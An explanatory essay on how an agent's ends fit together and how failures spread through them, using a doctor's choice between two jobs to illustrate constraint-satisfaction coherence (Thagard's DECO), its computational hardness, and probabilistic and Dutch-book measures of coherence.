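# Coherence, Integration and Fragility in Agents' Systems of Ends

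## Ends, the links between them, and what counts as a failure

An end is something an agent aims at. The agent may be a person, an organisation or a computer program that pursues goals. Most agents have more than one end, and those ends are usually linked. People pursue some things for the sake of others, and one activity often serves several purposes. Nearly all of these links rest on beliefs about how the world works. An agent's system of ends consists of its ends, the links among them, and the beliefs those links rest on. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied such systems, and they disagree about what happens to the rest of a system when one part fails.

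A single example can illustrate most of the ideas. A doctor wants to live near her parents and to treat patients. The clinic in her parents' village has offered her a job that would serve both ends. A hospital in a distant city has also offered her a job, but that job would serve only her wish to treat patients. She cannot take both jobs.

### Ends, means and beliefs

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, sorts ends by the reason someone has for pursuing them, using a two-mile run as an example. If I run just to be out running, the run is a final end, which I want for its own sake. If I run in order to be healthy, it is an instrumental end, a means to something further. If I run because I want some aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because the run is itself the exercise. These kinds can overlap, as when someone runs both because she loves running and for her health.

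Suppose that both of the doctor's ends are final. The clinic job also becomes an end once she sets out to get it, and it connects to her final ends in two ways. It pays her a salary in the village, which helps her live near her parents. It is more closely connected to treating patients, because seeing patients at the clinic is treating patients. Both connections make the job a means under the broad definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), which covers whatever may help to bring about an end, even if it is not certain to work. That includes meeting a precondition (registering for a conference) and preventing an obstacle (a vaccination that keeps a pupil from missing the school year).

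Psychologists name these links in goal-systems theory, which treats goals and means as a network of associations. A unifinal means serves one goal and doesn't affect the others, while a multifinal means serves several. In *Counterfinality*, Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues (2018) study counterfinal means, which serve one goal and harm another. The clinic job is multifinal, but the hospital job is counterfinal because it takes the doctor away from her parents. Schumpe and colleagues also describe a "dilution effect" from earlier experiments, in which people tend to judge a means less effective for one goal when it also serves another. So the doctor might underrate the clinic as a place to practise medicine just because it is also close to home.

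Each of these links depends on a belief. The doctor believes that the clinic will stay open, that her parents will stay in the village, and that nobody could hold both jobs. Her plan can be perfectly coherent even if one of these beliefs is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing the petrol with tonic is a terrible idea, even though it fits everything the person wants and believes.

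### Coherence, integration and dominant ends

Coherence is how well the members of a system fit together, and judgments of it depend on the measure used and on how much of the system one considers. A man who wants health above all may still intend, out of habit, to smoke. Smoking fits that intention but conflicts with what he wants most. Ends can also be compatible with an agent's beliefs individually but not together. For example, a doctor may want two jobs and believe that either is possible but not both. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, make this point about artificial agents, whose designers had often checked goals against the agent's beliefs only one at a time.

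A system of ends is more integrated the more links of dependence join its members and the stronger those links are. Integration can be uneven across a system. In *Who Is a Meaning of Life For*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, the philosopher Elijah Millgram recalls a childhood in which the drives to read, to write and to have opinions competed for his time. Philosophy later linked these drives, because he read and wrote in order to work out philosophical problems. His habit of doodling remained separate, presumably because it didn't help him do philosophy. If he had lost interest in philosophy, we would expect his reading and writing to suffer but his doodling to continue.

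A dominant end is a single end that all the agent's other ends serve. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, contrasts it with an inclusive end, a plan that orders several aims without making them all means to one thing. He takes his example of a dominant end from Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that serving God was the only reason to prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one. In Rawls's strict version, the dominant end takes absolute precedence, so the agent never gives up any of it for something else.

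Rawls sees why people find the idea of a single dominant end attractive. A traveller who wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum may have no common measure for choosing between Rome and Paris. With a dominant end, every such choice would become a calculation about means. But Rawls thinks that subordinating all our aims to one end "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad". *Dominant end theories* (Reidy, 2014) summarises his view that a rational plan is a coherently ordered system of ends, which a person can have without a dominant end.

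It is easy to run coherence, integration and dominance together, so here is a small case of each without the other two.

- Coherence: a man sings in a choir, grows tomatoes and writes to an old friend once a month. These ends never compete for his time or money. If the choir folded, the tomatoes and the letters would go on as before, and no further end stands above them. (He does well on a measure that looks only for conflict. A measure that gives credit for active support would rate him lower.)
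- Integration: a woman runs a restaurant with her brother. She wants the restaurant to survive and she wants to stay close to him. The restaurant needs his cooking, and without the restaurant the two of them would hardly meet, so each end leans heavily on the other. But the restaurant can survive only if she cuts his pay, and he would not forgive her for it. She puts neither end above the other.
- A dominant end: a retired man wants above all to be well known in his town. To that end he has entered both the marathon and the baking contest, though he enjoys running and baking enough to keep them up without any fame. His training diet rules out tasting cakes. The ends fit badly, and the links are few and weak.

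That last case can't be quite pure, because the links between a dominant end and the ends that serve it always bring at least a little integration. The doctor has no dominant end. If she settles on the clinic, her system is coherent and moderately integrated, since one job serves both of her final ends.

### Alternative support and joint requirement

Two systems with the same number of links can respond very differently to a loss, because supports combine in different ways. In alternative support, any one of several supports is enough to keep an end in place. The doctor's end of treating patients has alternative support, since either job would let her do it. In a joint requirement, the end depends on all of several supports. If the clinic is her only way of living near her parents, that end depends on both the clinic staying open and her parents staying where they are.

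This difference affects what counts as incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly there need not be incoherent, because she may intend to go by sea. She is incoherent if she refuses a means she believes is necessary. Similarly, the doctor can turn down the clinic and still consistently intend to treat patients, but she can't still consistently intend to live near her parents if she believes no other job would get her there.

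Theorists of argument draw a parallel distinction between linked premises, which support a conclusion jointly, and convergent premises, which support it separately (Yu, 2025, *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*). A common test is to remove one premise and see what support remains. Real cases can be hard to classify. For example, the premises in "His swimming suit is wet; his hair is plastered down; therefore he's been swimming" can be read as linked or convergent.

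Part of the difficulty is that some versions of the test check whether any support remains, while others check whether enough remains. The choice of version can change the result in the doctor's case. Suppose the clinic pays badly, and her two ends together would justify the pay cut but neither would alone. If she lost one end, she would still have some reason to accept the job, but not enough. This is a joint requirement, because alternative support requires a single end to be enough by itself.

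Yu also objects to the removal test itself. Consider the argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and because it is easier to install. Most readers would take these as two separate reasons, but both are false. When we remove one, the other still gives the conclusion no support, so the test wrongly classifies them as working jointly. A similar mistake can happen with ends. The hospital job is a backup for the clinic job only if the hospital still has the vacancy. An agent can believe they have two supports when only one is sound, and not find out until they lose that one.

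A support must also be something the end relies on now. Schmidtz imagines Kate, who as a teenager wanted to settle on some career and chose surgery. If she now pursues surgery for its own sake, that end no longer depends on her teenage wish, even though the wish led her to it. Because the reasons for choosing an end can differ from the reasons for pursuing it, an end's history is a poor guide to what would undermine it.

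### Local failures

A local failure is the loss of one member of the system. An end may become unattainable or stop mattering, a means may break down, or a belief may prove false.

If the clinic closes, she loses a means to both of her ends, but only one becomes unreachable. She can still treat patients at the hospital, but the clinic was her only means of living near her parents.

Or say she stops caring about medicine. The hospital job then loses its whole point, while the clinic job would still keep her near her parents, though she may find the work dull. In Schmidtz's example, Kate wants to be a surgeon only for the prestige, so if she stops wanting prestige, she also loses her grounds for becoming a surgeon.

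Now suppose her parents turn out to be moving away. The clinic and what she wants haven't changed, but one of her beliefs was false, so the clinic is no longer linked to her parents. It is still a good place to treat patients, but so is the hospital, and she has lost her reason for preferring the clinic.

Finally, she might lose her medical licence. This is the worst of the four cases. She still wants to treat patients but no longer can. She can't take either job, and without the clinic job she loses her way of living near her parents. If she had merely stopped caring about medicine, she could still have taken the clinic job. She loses the same end in both cases, but the consequences for the rest of the system differ, so it matters how an end fails as well as which end it is.

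### Two ways of being robust

An agent's system of ends is robust if most of it survives a local failure, and fragile if a local failure tends to make much of the rest fail. An agent can be robust in two ways, and can be good at one but bad at the other.

A system of ends can withstand a failure if the failure doesn't spread. For example, when a clinic closes, a doctor's medical career is safe if a hospital can support it.

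In the other case, the failure spreads but is easy to repair. Suppose her parents are moving to the city. That upsets nearly all her plans: the clinic job, the rented house in the village, the second-hand car for house calls. But she can regain both of her final ends by accepting the hospital's offer. If her parents were moving abroad, to a country that doesn't recognise her licence, the initial damage would be much the same, but the repair would take years.

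Shapiro and Brewka show how easily an agent can recover when its failure was only a mistaken belief. Their artificial agent keeps a list, ranked by priority, of everything others have asked it to achieve, and adopts as goals the highest-ranked requests that are jointly compatible with its beliefs. A request that the agent believes impossible drops out of its goals but stays on the list, so the agent can take up the goal again if it learns it was mistaken. The doctor could do likewise on hearing that her parents' move was only a rumour, provided the clinic hasn't hired someone else in the meantime, though people don't often get an old option back without losing something.

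### The question and four positions

Is an agent with tightly integrated ends more robust or more fragile than one with a loose collection of ends? More links give a failure more paths to spread along, but they may also give each end more support. There are four main positions, though the last mainly challenges the value of coherence itself rather than answering the question.

- Integration protects: Richardson (1994), in *Practical coherence*, argues that the warrant for a person's norms lies dispersed among them, and that connecting the norms gathers it, so that they support one another.
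- A single organising project endangers: Millgram (2019) argues from the biography of John Stuart Mill, who built his life around the utilitarian programme of reform, that living one's life as a project undermines its coherence.
- Separation protects: if an agent keeps its activities, or its bodies of belief, apart from one another, a failure in one has little chance of reaching the others.
- Coherence has no authority of its own: a madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the right button is entirely coherent, and on this view the fit among his attitudes gives him no reason at all to press it.

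## Coherence as the satisfaction of constraints among goals and actions

All four positions depend on some idea of ends fitting together, which is usually left vague. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), the philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt defined coherence precisely enough for a computer to calculate it. Their definition covers beliefs and scientific theories as well as ends.

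### The definition

The definition starts from a set of elements, which can be goals, actions, beliefs or anything else an agent might accept or reject. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they fit together, as when an action helps to achieve a goal, and a negative constraint if they conflict, as when two actions are incompatible. Each constraint has a weight that represents its strength.

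The agent must divide the elements into a set that it accepts and a set that it rejects. Accepting a belief means judging it true, while accepting an action or goal means judging it desirable. The agent satisfies a positive constraint by accepting both elements or rejecting both, and a negative constraint by accepting one and rejecting the other. The score *W* is the sum of the weights of the satisfied constraints, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest *W*.

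A large system can have a high *W* just because it has many constraints. To correct for size, Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest dividing *W* by the highest score that any partition of the system's elements could reach. Since that maximum is often unknown, they also suggest dividing *W* by the total weight of the constraints, which is easy to calculate.

*W* gives credit for support as well as for the absence of conflict, so the choir singer's three unconnected ends score zero. This agrees with Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, who argue that a set of unrelated attitudes isn't coherent merely because nothing in it clashes. (Probability theorists use "coherent" differently, for degrees of belief that obey the axioms of probability.)

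### Deliberative coherence and Howard's job offer

Thagard had already applied the idea to decisions, together with Elijah Millgram. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, argue that the right plan is often the more coherent one, and describe a program that looks for it. Thagard (2001), in *How to Make Decisions*, lists the theory's six principles, which use "factor" for either an action or a goal:

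1. Symmetry: if one factor coheres with another, the second coheres equally with the first.
2. Facilitation: actions that together help to achieve a goal cohere with the goal and with one another. The more actions the goal requires, the weaker the coherence.
3. Incompatibility: two factors are strongly incoherent if an agent can't have both, and weakly incoherent if having both is difficult.
4. Goal priority: some goals are desirable for reasons other than coherence.
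5. Judgment: what helps or hinders what can depend on factual beliefs, which must themselves cohere with the evidence and with other beliefs.
6. Decision: people decide by assessing the overall coherence of a set of actions and goals.

The program, DECO (short for "Deliberative Coherence"), represents each factor as a unit in a small artificial neural network. Units for coherent factors excite each other, and units for incoherent factors inhibit each other. A special unit that is always active feeds activation to any goal that has priority. Activation then spreads until every unit settles at a value between −1 and 1. The agent accepts factors with positive values and rejects those with negative values.

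Thagard and Millgram tried the program on a decision theorist called Howard, who can't decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. They gave Howard three goals with a full priority of 1: increasing scientific understanding, keeping his family happy and keeping himself happy. Six more goals had no priority of their own. Moving would serve prestige, salary, excitement and an intellectual environment, while staying would serve his own comfort and his family's comfort. Some goals also served others. For example, his happiness and his family's happiness contributed to each other, and scientific understanding contributed to prestige and excitement. Moving and staying were fully incompatible, and his own comfort was half incompatible with excitement.

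DECO selected moving. The unit for staying ended below zero, and Howard's own comfort ended much weaker than his other goals because it conflicted with the better-supported goal of excitement. When Thagard and Millgram made both kinds of comfort intrinsically desirable, the program selected staying instead.

They had set nearly all the weights to 1 because they lacked detail about Howard, so the run illustrates the theory but isn't evidence about how people decide. They defend the crude numbers by saying that the pattern of coherence relations matters more. But in the second run, the pattern among Howard's goals and actions stayed the same and only the priorities changed, yet the decision reversed.

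Ordinary cost-benefit calculation typically gives each goal a fixed weight, rates each option against each goal, and adds up the results. In DECO, the goals can become more or less important. Thagard's example is a student who at first wants above all to have fun at the weekend, but finds that fun matters less once it competes with an exam and next term's fees. The agent can also add a goal to make the others fit together. An academic torn between teaching and research might decide to write a book based on a course, which would serve both. In the report's terms, the new end increases both integration and coherence, and neither of the old ends has to become dominant.

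### Scoring the doctor's choice

The doctor's case is small enough to score by hand. It has four elements: the clinic job, the hospital job, living near her parents, and treating patients. Let each "serves" link have a weight of 1 and the incompatibility between the two jobs a weight of 1.5. Each final end also has a priority of 1, which counts towards the score only if she accepts that end. The weights and priorities add up to 6.5.

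| Constraint or priority | Weight | Clinic open: she takes the job and keeps both ends | Clinic closed: hospital job, both ends kept | Clinic closed: hospital job, parents dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic serves living near parents | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinic serves treating patients | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital serves treating patients | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two jobs are incompatible | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
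| Priority of living near parents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Priority of treating patients | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With the clinic open, no division scores higher than 5.5. The second-best division accepts both jobs and both ends and scores 5, even though she can't take both jobs. The definition allows this because every constraint is soft, so a division can violate one and lose only its weight. If the incompatibility had weighed less than 1, this impossible plan would have scored highest.

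Now the clinic closes, so the job there must go in the rejected set. The best available score is 4.5, which she can reach in two ways. In both she takes the hospital job and treats patients, but in one she still wants to live near her parents, though she has no means of doing so, and in the other she has stopped wanting to. Keeping that end adds its priority to the score, while dropping it adds the weight of its link to the clinic, because a positive constraint is also satisfied when both elements are rejected. Keeping the end therefore scores higher only if its priority is greater than the weight of that link. Here both are 1, so the two options tie.

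Aesop's fox does something similar when he can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses people whose wants shrink to fit what they can get. He distinguishes this adjustment, which happens without the person's noticing, from a deliberate effort to change what one wants. *W* is the same in both cases. Thagard's account of decision making is closer to the first, since he thinks that people maximise coherence unconsciously and become aware only of the result, as a feeling that one option is preferable.

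The fall in *W* doesn't work as a measure of the damage. Suppose living near her parents has a priority of 0.5. When the clinic closes, the best score falls from 5 to 4.5, and she drops the end. If the priority is 1.5, the best score falls from 6 to 5, and she keeps the end. The fall is twice as large in the case where both her ends survive. Dividing *W* by the best reachable score doesn't work either, because her best option after the closure always gets the maximum score of 1.

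A backup can make an agent more robust while lowering her coherence score, which makes it hard to infer robustness from coherence. Without the hospital in the example, the clinic plan satisfies every constraint and scores 4 out of 4. With the hospital, it scores 5.5 out of 6.5, or 85 per cent, partly because she is turning down something that would serve one of her ends. Yet the hospital would save her medical career if the clinic closed.

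Part of the trouble is that the definition covers only pairs of elements. Suppose an end has no priority of its own and two supports, each linked to it with a weight of 1, and one support fails. Keeping the end satisfies the link to the remaining support, and dropping it satisfies the link to the failed one, so the score is tied. The end should stay if either support is enough and go if both are needed, but the two cases have the same constraints and so the same scores. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that they can't represent three propositions that are inconsistent only when taken together. Millgram (2011), in *Relativism, Coherence, and the Problems of Philosophy*, runs into the same limit when he suggests that the problems of philosophy form one huge coherence problem. He says its graph would need "hyperedges", which can join more than two elements.

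### Why priorities are needed

If no element has priority, swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves *W* unchanged, because each constraint depends only on whether two elements are on the same side, and the swap doesn't change that.

The doctor's case shows how bad this is. Without priorities, taking the clinic job and keeping both ends scores 3.5 out of 4.5. The opposite plan is to take the hospital job and give up both ends, including treating patients, which was the only reason to take that job. It also scores 3.5. With the priorities restored, the sensible plan scores 5.5 and the opposite plan still scores 3.5.

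The cognitive scientists Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) argue in *Coherence* that a person who came to disbelieve everything she now believes, and to believe everything she now disbelieves, would think the Moon is made of cheese and be just as coherent as before. Van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, conclude that on this model a person has as much justification for believing any statement as for disbelieving it.

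That conclusion holds only for what Thagard and Verbeurgt call a pure coherence problem, which favours no element in advance. They distinguish it from a foundational problem, in which certain elements must be accepted, and a discriminating problem, in which certain elements are favoured but can still be rejected. They say that all the theories implemented so far treat coherence problems as discriminating. The favoured elements are the results of observation in science and final ends in decisions.

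This answers the objection in most cases. A swap changes the score by the difference between the priorities of the accepted elements and those of the rejected ones. If two rival ends have equal priority and nothing else is at stake, the tie remains, which seems right.

The drawback of this answer is that priorities have to come from somewhere other than coherence. Thagard and Millgram mention biological needs, indoctrination and comparison with other people as possible sources. In the doctor's case, priority determines whether she pursues both ends or abandons them, and whether she keeps one of them after the clinic is gone. The links among her ends are not enough to determine either outcome.

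### Why the best division is hard to find

Four elements allow only 16 divisions, which anyone can check one by one, but a hundred elements allow 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. Millgram conjectured in 1991 that no shortcut would always work, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved a precise version of this conjecture.

Their proof uses a known problem called MAX CUT, in which a network of points joined by lines must be split into two groups of points so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. If each point becomes an element and each line a negative constraint, maximising *W* is the same task. A fast method for maximising coherence would therefore also solve MAX CUT quickly, along with a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Problems at least as hard as that family are called NP-hard. Unless the whole family can be solved quickly, which few computer scientists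 expect, the time needed to solve every coherence problem exactly grows faster than any fixed power of the number of elements.

The difficulty arises when constraints conflict, so that no division can satisfy them all. The doctor's case is a small example, because both jobs serve the goal of treating patients but exclude each other. If all the constraints are positive, the agent can satisfy them by accepting everything. If some are negative but a division still satisfies every constraint, the agent can find it quickly by starting from one element and following the links.

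Thagard and Verbeurgt compare five ways of looking for the best division. Only exhaustive search, which tries every division, always finds it.

The incremental method takes the elements one at a time and accepts or rejects each, depending on which adds more to the score, with ties going to rejection. Its results depend heavily on the order. Suppose the doctor considers treating patients first and the hospital second, and accepts both. When she comes to the clinic, rejecting it adds 1.5 and accepting it adds 1, so she rejects it. Living near her parents is then a tie, so she rejects that too. Her final score is 4.5, but it would have been 5.5 if she had considered the clinic before the hospital. Thagard and Verbeurgt don't recommend the method, though they suspect that people with limited attention and memory often reason this way.

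The greedy method starts from a random division and repeatedly moves whichever single element raises the score most, until no move raises it. Suppose the news of the clinic's closure was a mistake, and the doctor, who now plans to work at the hospital, revises her plans in this way. Her two possible responses to the closure, keeping the end of living near her parents or dropping it, had tied on *W*, but only the first lets her return to the clinic by this method. If she kept the end, accepting the clinic raises her score from 4.5 to 5, and then rejecting the hospital raises it to 5.5. If she dropped it, no single change raises her score, so she stays at the hospital.

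The connectionist method is the one DECO uses. At each step, a unit adds up the activations of its neighbours, each multiplied by the weight of the link, to get a net input. If the net input is positive,

new activation = old activation × (1 − *d*) + net input × (1 − old activation),

where *d* is a small rate of decay, such as 0.05. If the net input is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1). This keeps activations within their limits. Nothing guarantees that the network will settle, or that it will settle on the best division. In practice it has behaved well. A related program that retrieves analogies ran networks of more than 400 units and 10,000 links, and they settled in under 200 cycles.

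The fifth method, semidefinite programming, replaces the either-or problem with a smoother one that computers can solve efficiently, then rounds the solution to a division. Michel Goemans and David Williamson had shown that this works for MAX CUT, and Thagard and Verbeurgt extended the result to coherence. The method guarantees at least 0.878 of the best possible score, compared with the older guarantee of 0.5 for MAX CUT. On the examples they tried, it gave the same results as the connectionist programs, except in how it broke ties.

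Van Rooij and Wright object to using such methods to explain how people think, because people who follow a procedure that sometimes misses the maximum of *W* aren't maximising *W*. Anyone who claims that people maximise coherence must explain what makes real-life networks easier than the worst cases. The agreement among Thagard and Verbeurgt's methods is some evidence that the networks they studied are easy, but they built those networks themselves.

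### A near-best score can go with a very different plan

The 0.878 guarantee applies only to a plan's score, so an impossible plan can meet it. With the clinic open, the doctor's impossible plan of taking both jobs scores 5 out of a best possible 5.5, or 91 per cent, which is above the guaranteed 87.8 per cent.

A larger example shows that two divisions of the elements can have similar scores and still differ greatly. Suppose two clusters of elements are each held together by positive constraints with a total weight of 10, and a single positive constraint of weight 1 joins them. Accepting everything scores 21. If the agent instead rejects every element in one cluster, the constraints inside that cluster are still satisfied, because its elements remain on the same side, and only the joining constraint fails. The score is 20 out of 21, or 95 per cent, yet the agent has given up half of what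 it accepted before. Increasing the weight of the constraints within the clusters brings the ratio as close to 1 as one likes. Blokpoel and van Rooij report that, in general, a division whose score is close to the best can be arbitrarily different from the best division, and that no efficient method can guarantee to find one that differs from it in only a fixed number of elements.

Priorities reduce the problem but do not remove it. If the rejected cluster contained three final ends with a priority of 1 each, rejecting it would leave 20 out of 24, or 83 per cent. If it contained one final end and a great many means, rejecting it would leave 20 out of 22, or 91 per cent. The example also shows that *W* can be misleading for loosely connected agents, because the weaker the link between two parts of a system, the less *W* falls when one of them is rejected.

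Millgram had raised the problem against Thagard and Verbeurgt in *Coherence: The Price of the Ticket* (2000). He argued that anyone who appeals to coherence must state exactly which coherence problem they mean, since there are many candidates. If that problem is too hard to solve exactly, reasoners have to rely on approximations, which may give answers very different from the most coherent one. Even if the most coherent theory is likely to be true, that is no reason to accept one that is only nearly as coherent.

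Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, agrees that coherent views can be false, such as Osama bin Laden's. He argues that a coherent scientific theory is probably at least approximately true if it also explains more and more evidence over time and scientists discover why its mechanisms work. The germ theory of disease passes this test, because biologists later discovered how microbes infect cells. The phlogiston theory of burning was once coherent too, but nobody ever found a mechanism that explained it. *Coherence: The Price Is Right* (2012), Thagard's reply to Millgram, maintains that his account is good enough for theories of knowledge and ethics even though it can't guarantee that the most coherent theory is true.

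This seems a fair defence of some scientific theories, but it mostly concerns which coherent theories to trust, and less whether an approximate method will find the most coherent one. It is also hard to extend to ends, because they have no obvious counterpart to the underlying mechanisms that experiments might uncover. Thagard and Verbeurgt themselves call the problem of contact with the world "even more serious" for ethics than for belief.

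How much this matters for ends may depend on whether choosing them is more like discovery or engineering, a distinction Millgram draws. A discovery problem remains unsolved if several answers do equally well, whereas an engineer can pick any of several equally good designs for a bridge. Someone who thinks of choosing ends as a kind of design can therefore reasonably accept a near-best plan. But she should still check what the plan leaves out, because a plan with 95 per cent of the best possible score might omit half of what makes up her life.

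### Guarini's objections

In *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, Guarini (2003) criticises Thagard's use of the model for moral reasoning, and most of these criticisms apply to ends in general.

He objects that nothing settles the weights. Even if people agreed about every past case, several sets of weights might fit those cases and could give different results for the next one. In the doctor's case, the clinic is the best option while it is open, whether the priority of living near her parents is 0.5 or 1.5, so watching her take the job wouldn't show which weight is right. The difference shows only when the clinic closes and she either keeps the end or drops it. A model fitted to an agent's choices in good times may therefore be of little use for predicting what would survive a failure.

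Thagard admitted that he had no procedure for setting the weights people give to constraints. He hoped that discussion would lead them to a common set of constraints, after which the algorithms could produce agreement. Guarini replies that agreement about the constraints would still leave the weights open. He concedes that science is in a better position, because there is wide agreement about which theories should have won. Thagard's program for evaluating scientific theories, using the same settings throughout, picked the right ones in a variety of historical disputes.

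Guarini also points out that the score depends on how finely one divides the elements. Suppose the principle that an action is right only if it maximises happiness already entails that Jack did wrong by breaking a promise. If one derives a narrower principle about promises from this one and links it to the same conclusion, the conclusion gains coherence, even though the general principle already gave it the strongest possible support.

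The same thing can happen when an end loses its means. Suppose we describe the doctor's lost means as two elements, the clinic job and the rented house in the village, and link each to living near her parents with a weight of 1. Dropping the end now satisfies two links, while keeping it still scores 1 for its priority, so dropping it clearly wins where before there was a tie. The second principle of deliberative coherence partly answers this. If she needs both the job and the house, each link should be weaker, and a weight of 0.5 each restores the tie. That doesn't help with Guarini's own example, in which either of two principles leads to the conclusion on its own.

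Guarini's most important objection is that people can't use overall coherence in an argument. To defend one set of commitments as more coherent than another, someone would have to know both sets' coherence scores, and nobody can work these out in their head for more than a few elements. Thagard wants his model to describe how people reason at their best, but people reasoned well long before they had computers to calculate such scores. Guarini thinks it isn't enough for a network in the brain to settle on the most coherent set if the person can't give its coherence as a reason.

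The objection is weaker in a case as small as the doctor's, since she could write out the table and show it to her parents. It matters more if Thagard is right that people are normally aware of the result only as a feeling. Some months after the clinic closed, the doctor might notice that she no longer minded living far away. She couldn't tell from the feeling alone whether she had changed her mind about what matters or had just stopped wanting what she couldn't have.

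## Coherence measured by probability and by avoidable loss

The constraint score *W* depends on weights that someone has to choose, and it covers only pairs of elements. Philosophers have instead defined the coherence of beliefs in terms of probabilities, which removes the restriction to pairs. Statisticians and economists have mostly measured incoherence by how much the agent could lose because of it, and their method also works for preferences.

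### Agreement among beliefs

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the clinic will close this year (A) and a 20 per cent chance that her parents will leave the village this year (B). She puts the chance of both at 10 per cent, because the village depends on one factory, and both would become likely if it shut down.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two simple measures of how well A and B fit together. Tomoji Shogenji's is a ratio:

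P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) = 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 2.5

The bottom of the fraction is the chance that both would be true if they were unrelated. A ratio of 1 therefore means independence, and a higher ratio means that each makes the other more likely. Here, learning that the clinic will close would raise the chance of her parents leaving from 20 to 50 per cent, so the ratio is 2.5.

David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed measuring overlap instead:

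P(A and B) / P(A or B) = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3

Overlap is 0 when A and B can't both be true, and 1 when they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

Two cases can score the same on one measure and differently on another. Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, and two witnesses both accuse John. In a second case, both witnesses say only that it was John, Paul or Mary. The overlap is 1 in both cases because the witnesses agree completely, but Shogenji's ratio is 10 in the first case and about 3.3 in the second. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how much the witnesses agree, while the ratio measures how striking their agreement is.

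Both measures extend to larger sets, and both are zero for three propositions that are consistent in pairs but not together, a case *W* can't represent. But adding a proposition can never increase the overlap. If you hear that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety can't fly, and then that Tweety is a penguin, the third report explains the other two, so the set should become more coherent. Shogenji's ratio rises, but the overlap falls. Philosophers have since devised overlap measures without this defect, though they haven't agreed on a best measure.

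### Coherence and truth

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, that no measure of coherence can guarantee that reports that fit together well are probably true. Their assumptions favor coherence. Each report has some credibility of its own, and the reports are independent, so that once we know the facts, knowing what one witness reported doesn't help us predict what another will report. They also hold the witnesses' reliability fixed when comparing sets of reports, and assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what the witnesses report.

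The guarantee fails in this small example. Two witnesses separately name John. Each either knows who did it and tells the truth, or picks a suspect at random. The table gives the probability that John is guilty.

| Chance that each witness knows | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 93% |

Shogenji's ratio is 2 with two suspects and 10 with ten, so witnesses who agree on one of ten suspects count as more coherent than witnesses who agree on one of two. But when the witnesses mostly guess, the suspect they agree on is less likely to be the right one with ten suspects than with two. A measure that ranked the two cases in the opposite order would fail in the bottom row.

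Olsson's proof uses the same strategy against any measure that gives different scores to different cases of complete agreement. The overlap measure gives them all the same score, so his proof doesn't apply to it, but Bovens and Hartmann's does. They found two sets of three propositions whose order of probability reverses as the witnesses become more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Unlike Olsson, they also held the prior probability of the reported propositions fixed.

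These results rule out a guarantee, but coherence could still be a useful sign of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set was usually more probable. Some critics reject the proofs' assumptions. Michael Huemer objects to the definition of independence, and others want to hold more things fixed when comparing two sets, though this may make coherence track truth merely by definition.

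In everyday life, the assumption that reports are independent is often the one to worry about. Suppose two neighbours tell the doctor that the clinic is closing. If both heard it from the same postman, she has only one source, and if he was wrong, both reports are wrong.

### Incoherence as a guaranteed loss

The measures so far assume that the agent's degrees of belief, or credences, obey the axioms of probability, but people's credences often don't. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She should then consider 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends £1.20 and gets back £1, so she loses 20p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

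With credences of 0.7 and 0.7 she would lose 40p, so the size of the loss seems a good measure of how incoherent she is. But doubling the bets also doubles the loss without changing her credences, so we have to divide the loss by the size of the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, consider three ways to measure a single bet and two ways to combine several. For the woman with the rain tickets, these give six different scores:

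| Size of one bet | In this case | Loss divided by the largest bet | Loss divided by the sum of the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most the ticket seller could lose | 40p | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The most she could lose | 60p | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| The face value of the ticket | £1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The choice of divisor affects more than the scale. Suppose someone overpays for a ticket that is certain to pay £1. If we divide by the most she could lose, she scores 1 whether she pays £1.01 or £1.50, because she is certain to lose that amount. Dividing by face value gives 0.01 and 0.50, which is more sensible. Schervish and colleagues think face value has the better mathematical properties, although they haven't found a practical interpretation for it in betting.

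They also apply their measures to statisticians who always test hypotheses at the 5 per cent level, however precise the data. In one example, preferring that level to the 10 per cent level amounts to valuing a £1 ticket on the hypothesis at 72p or more. With less precise data, preferring it to the 1 per cent level amounts to valuing the same ticket at 70p or less. These valuations are inconsistent, but only slightly, as the loss is about 0.024 of the sum of what the statistician could lose on each bet.

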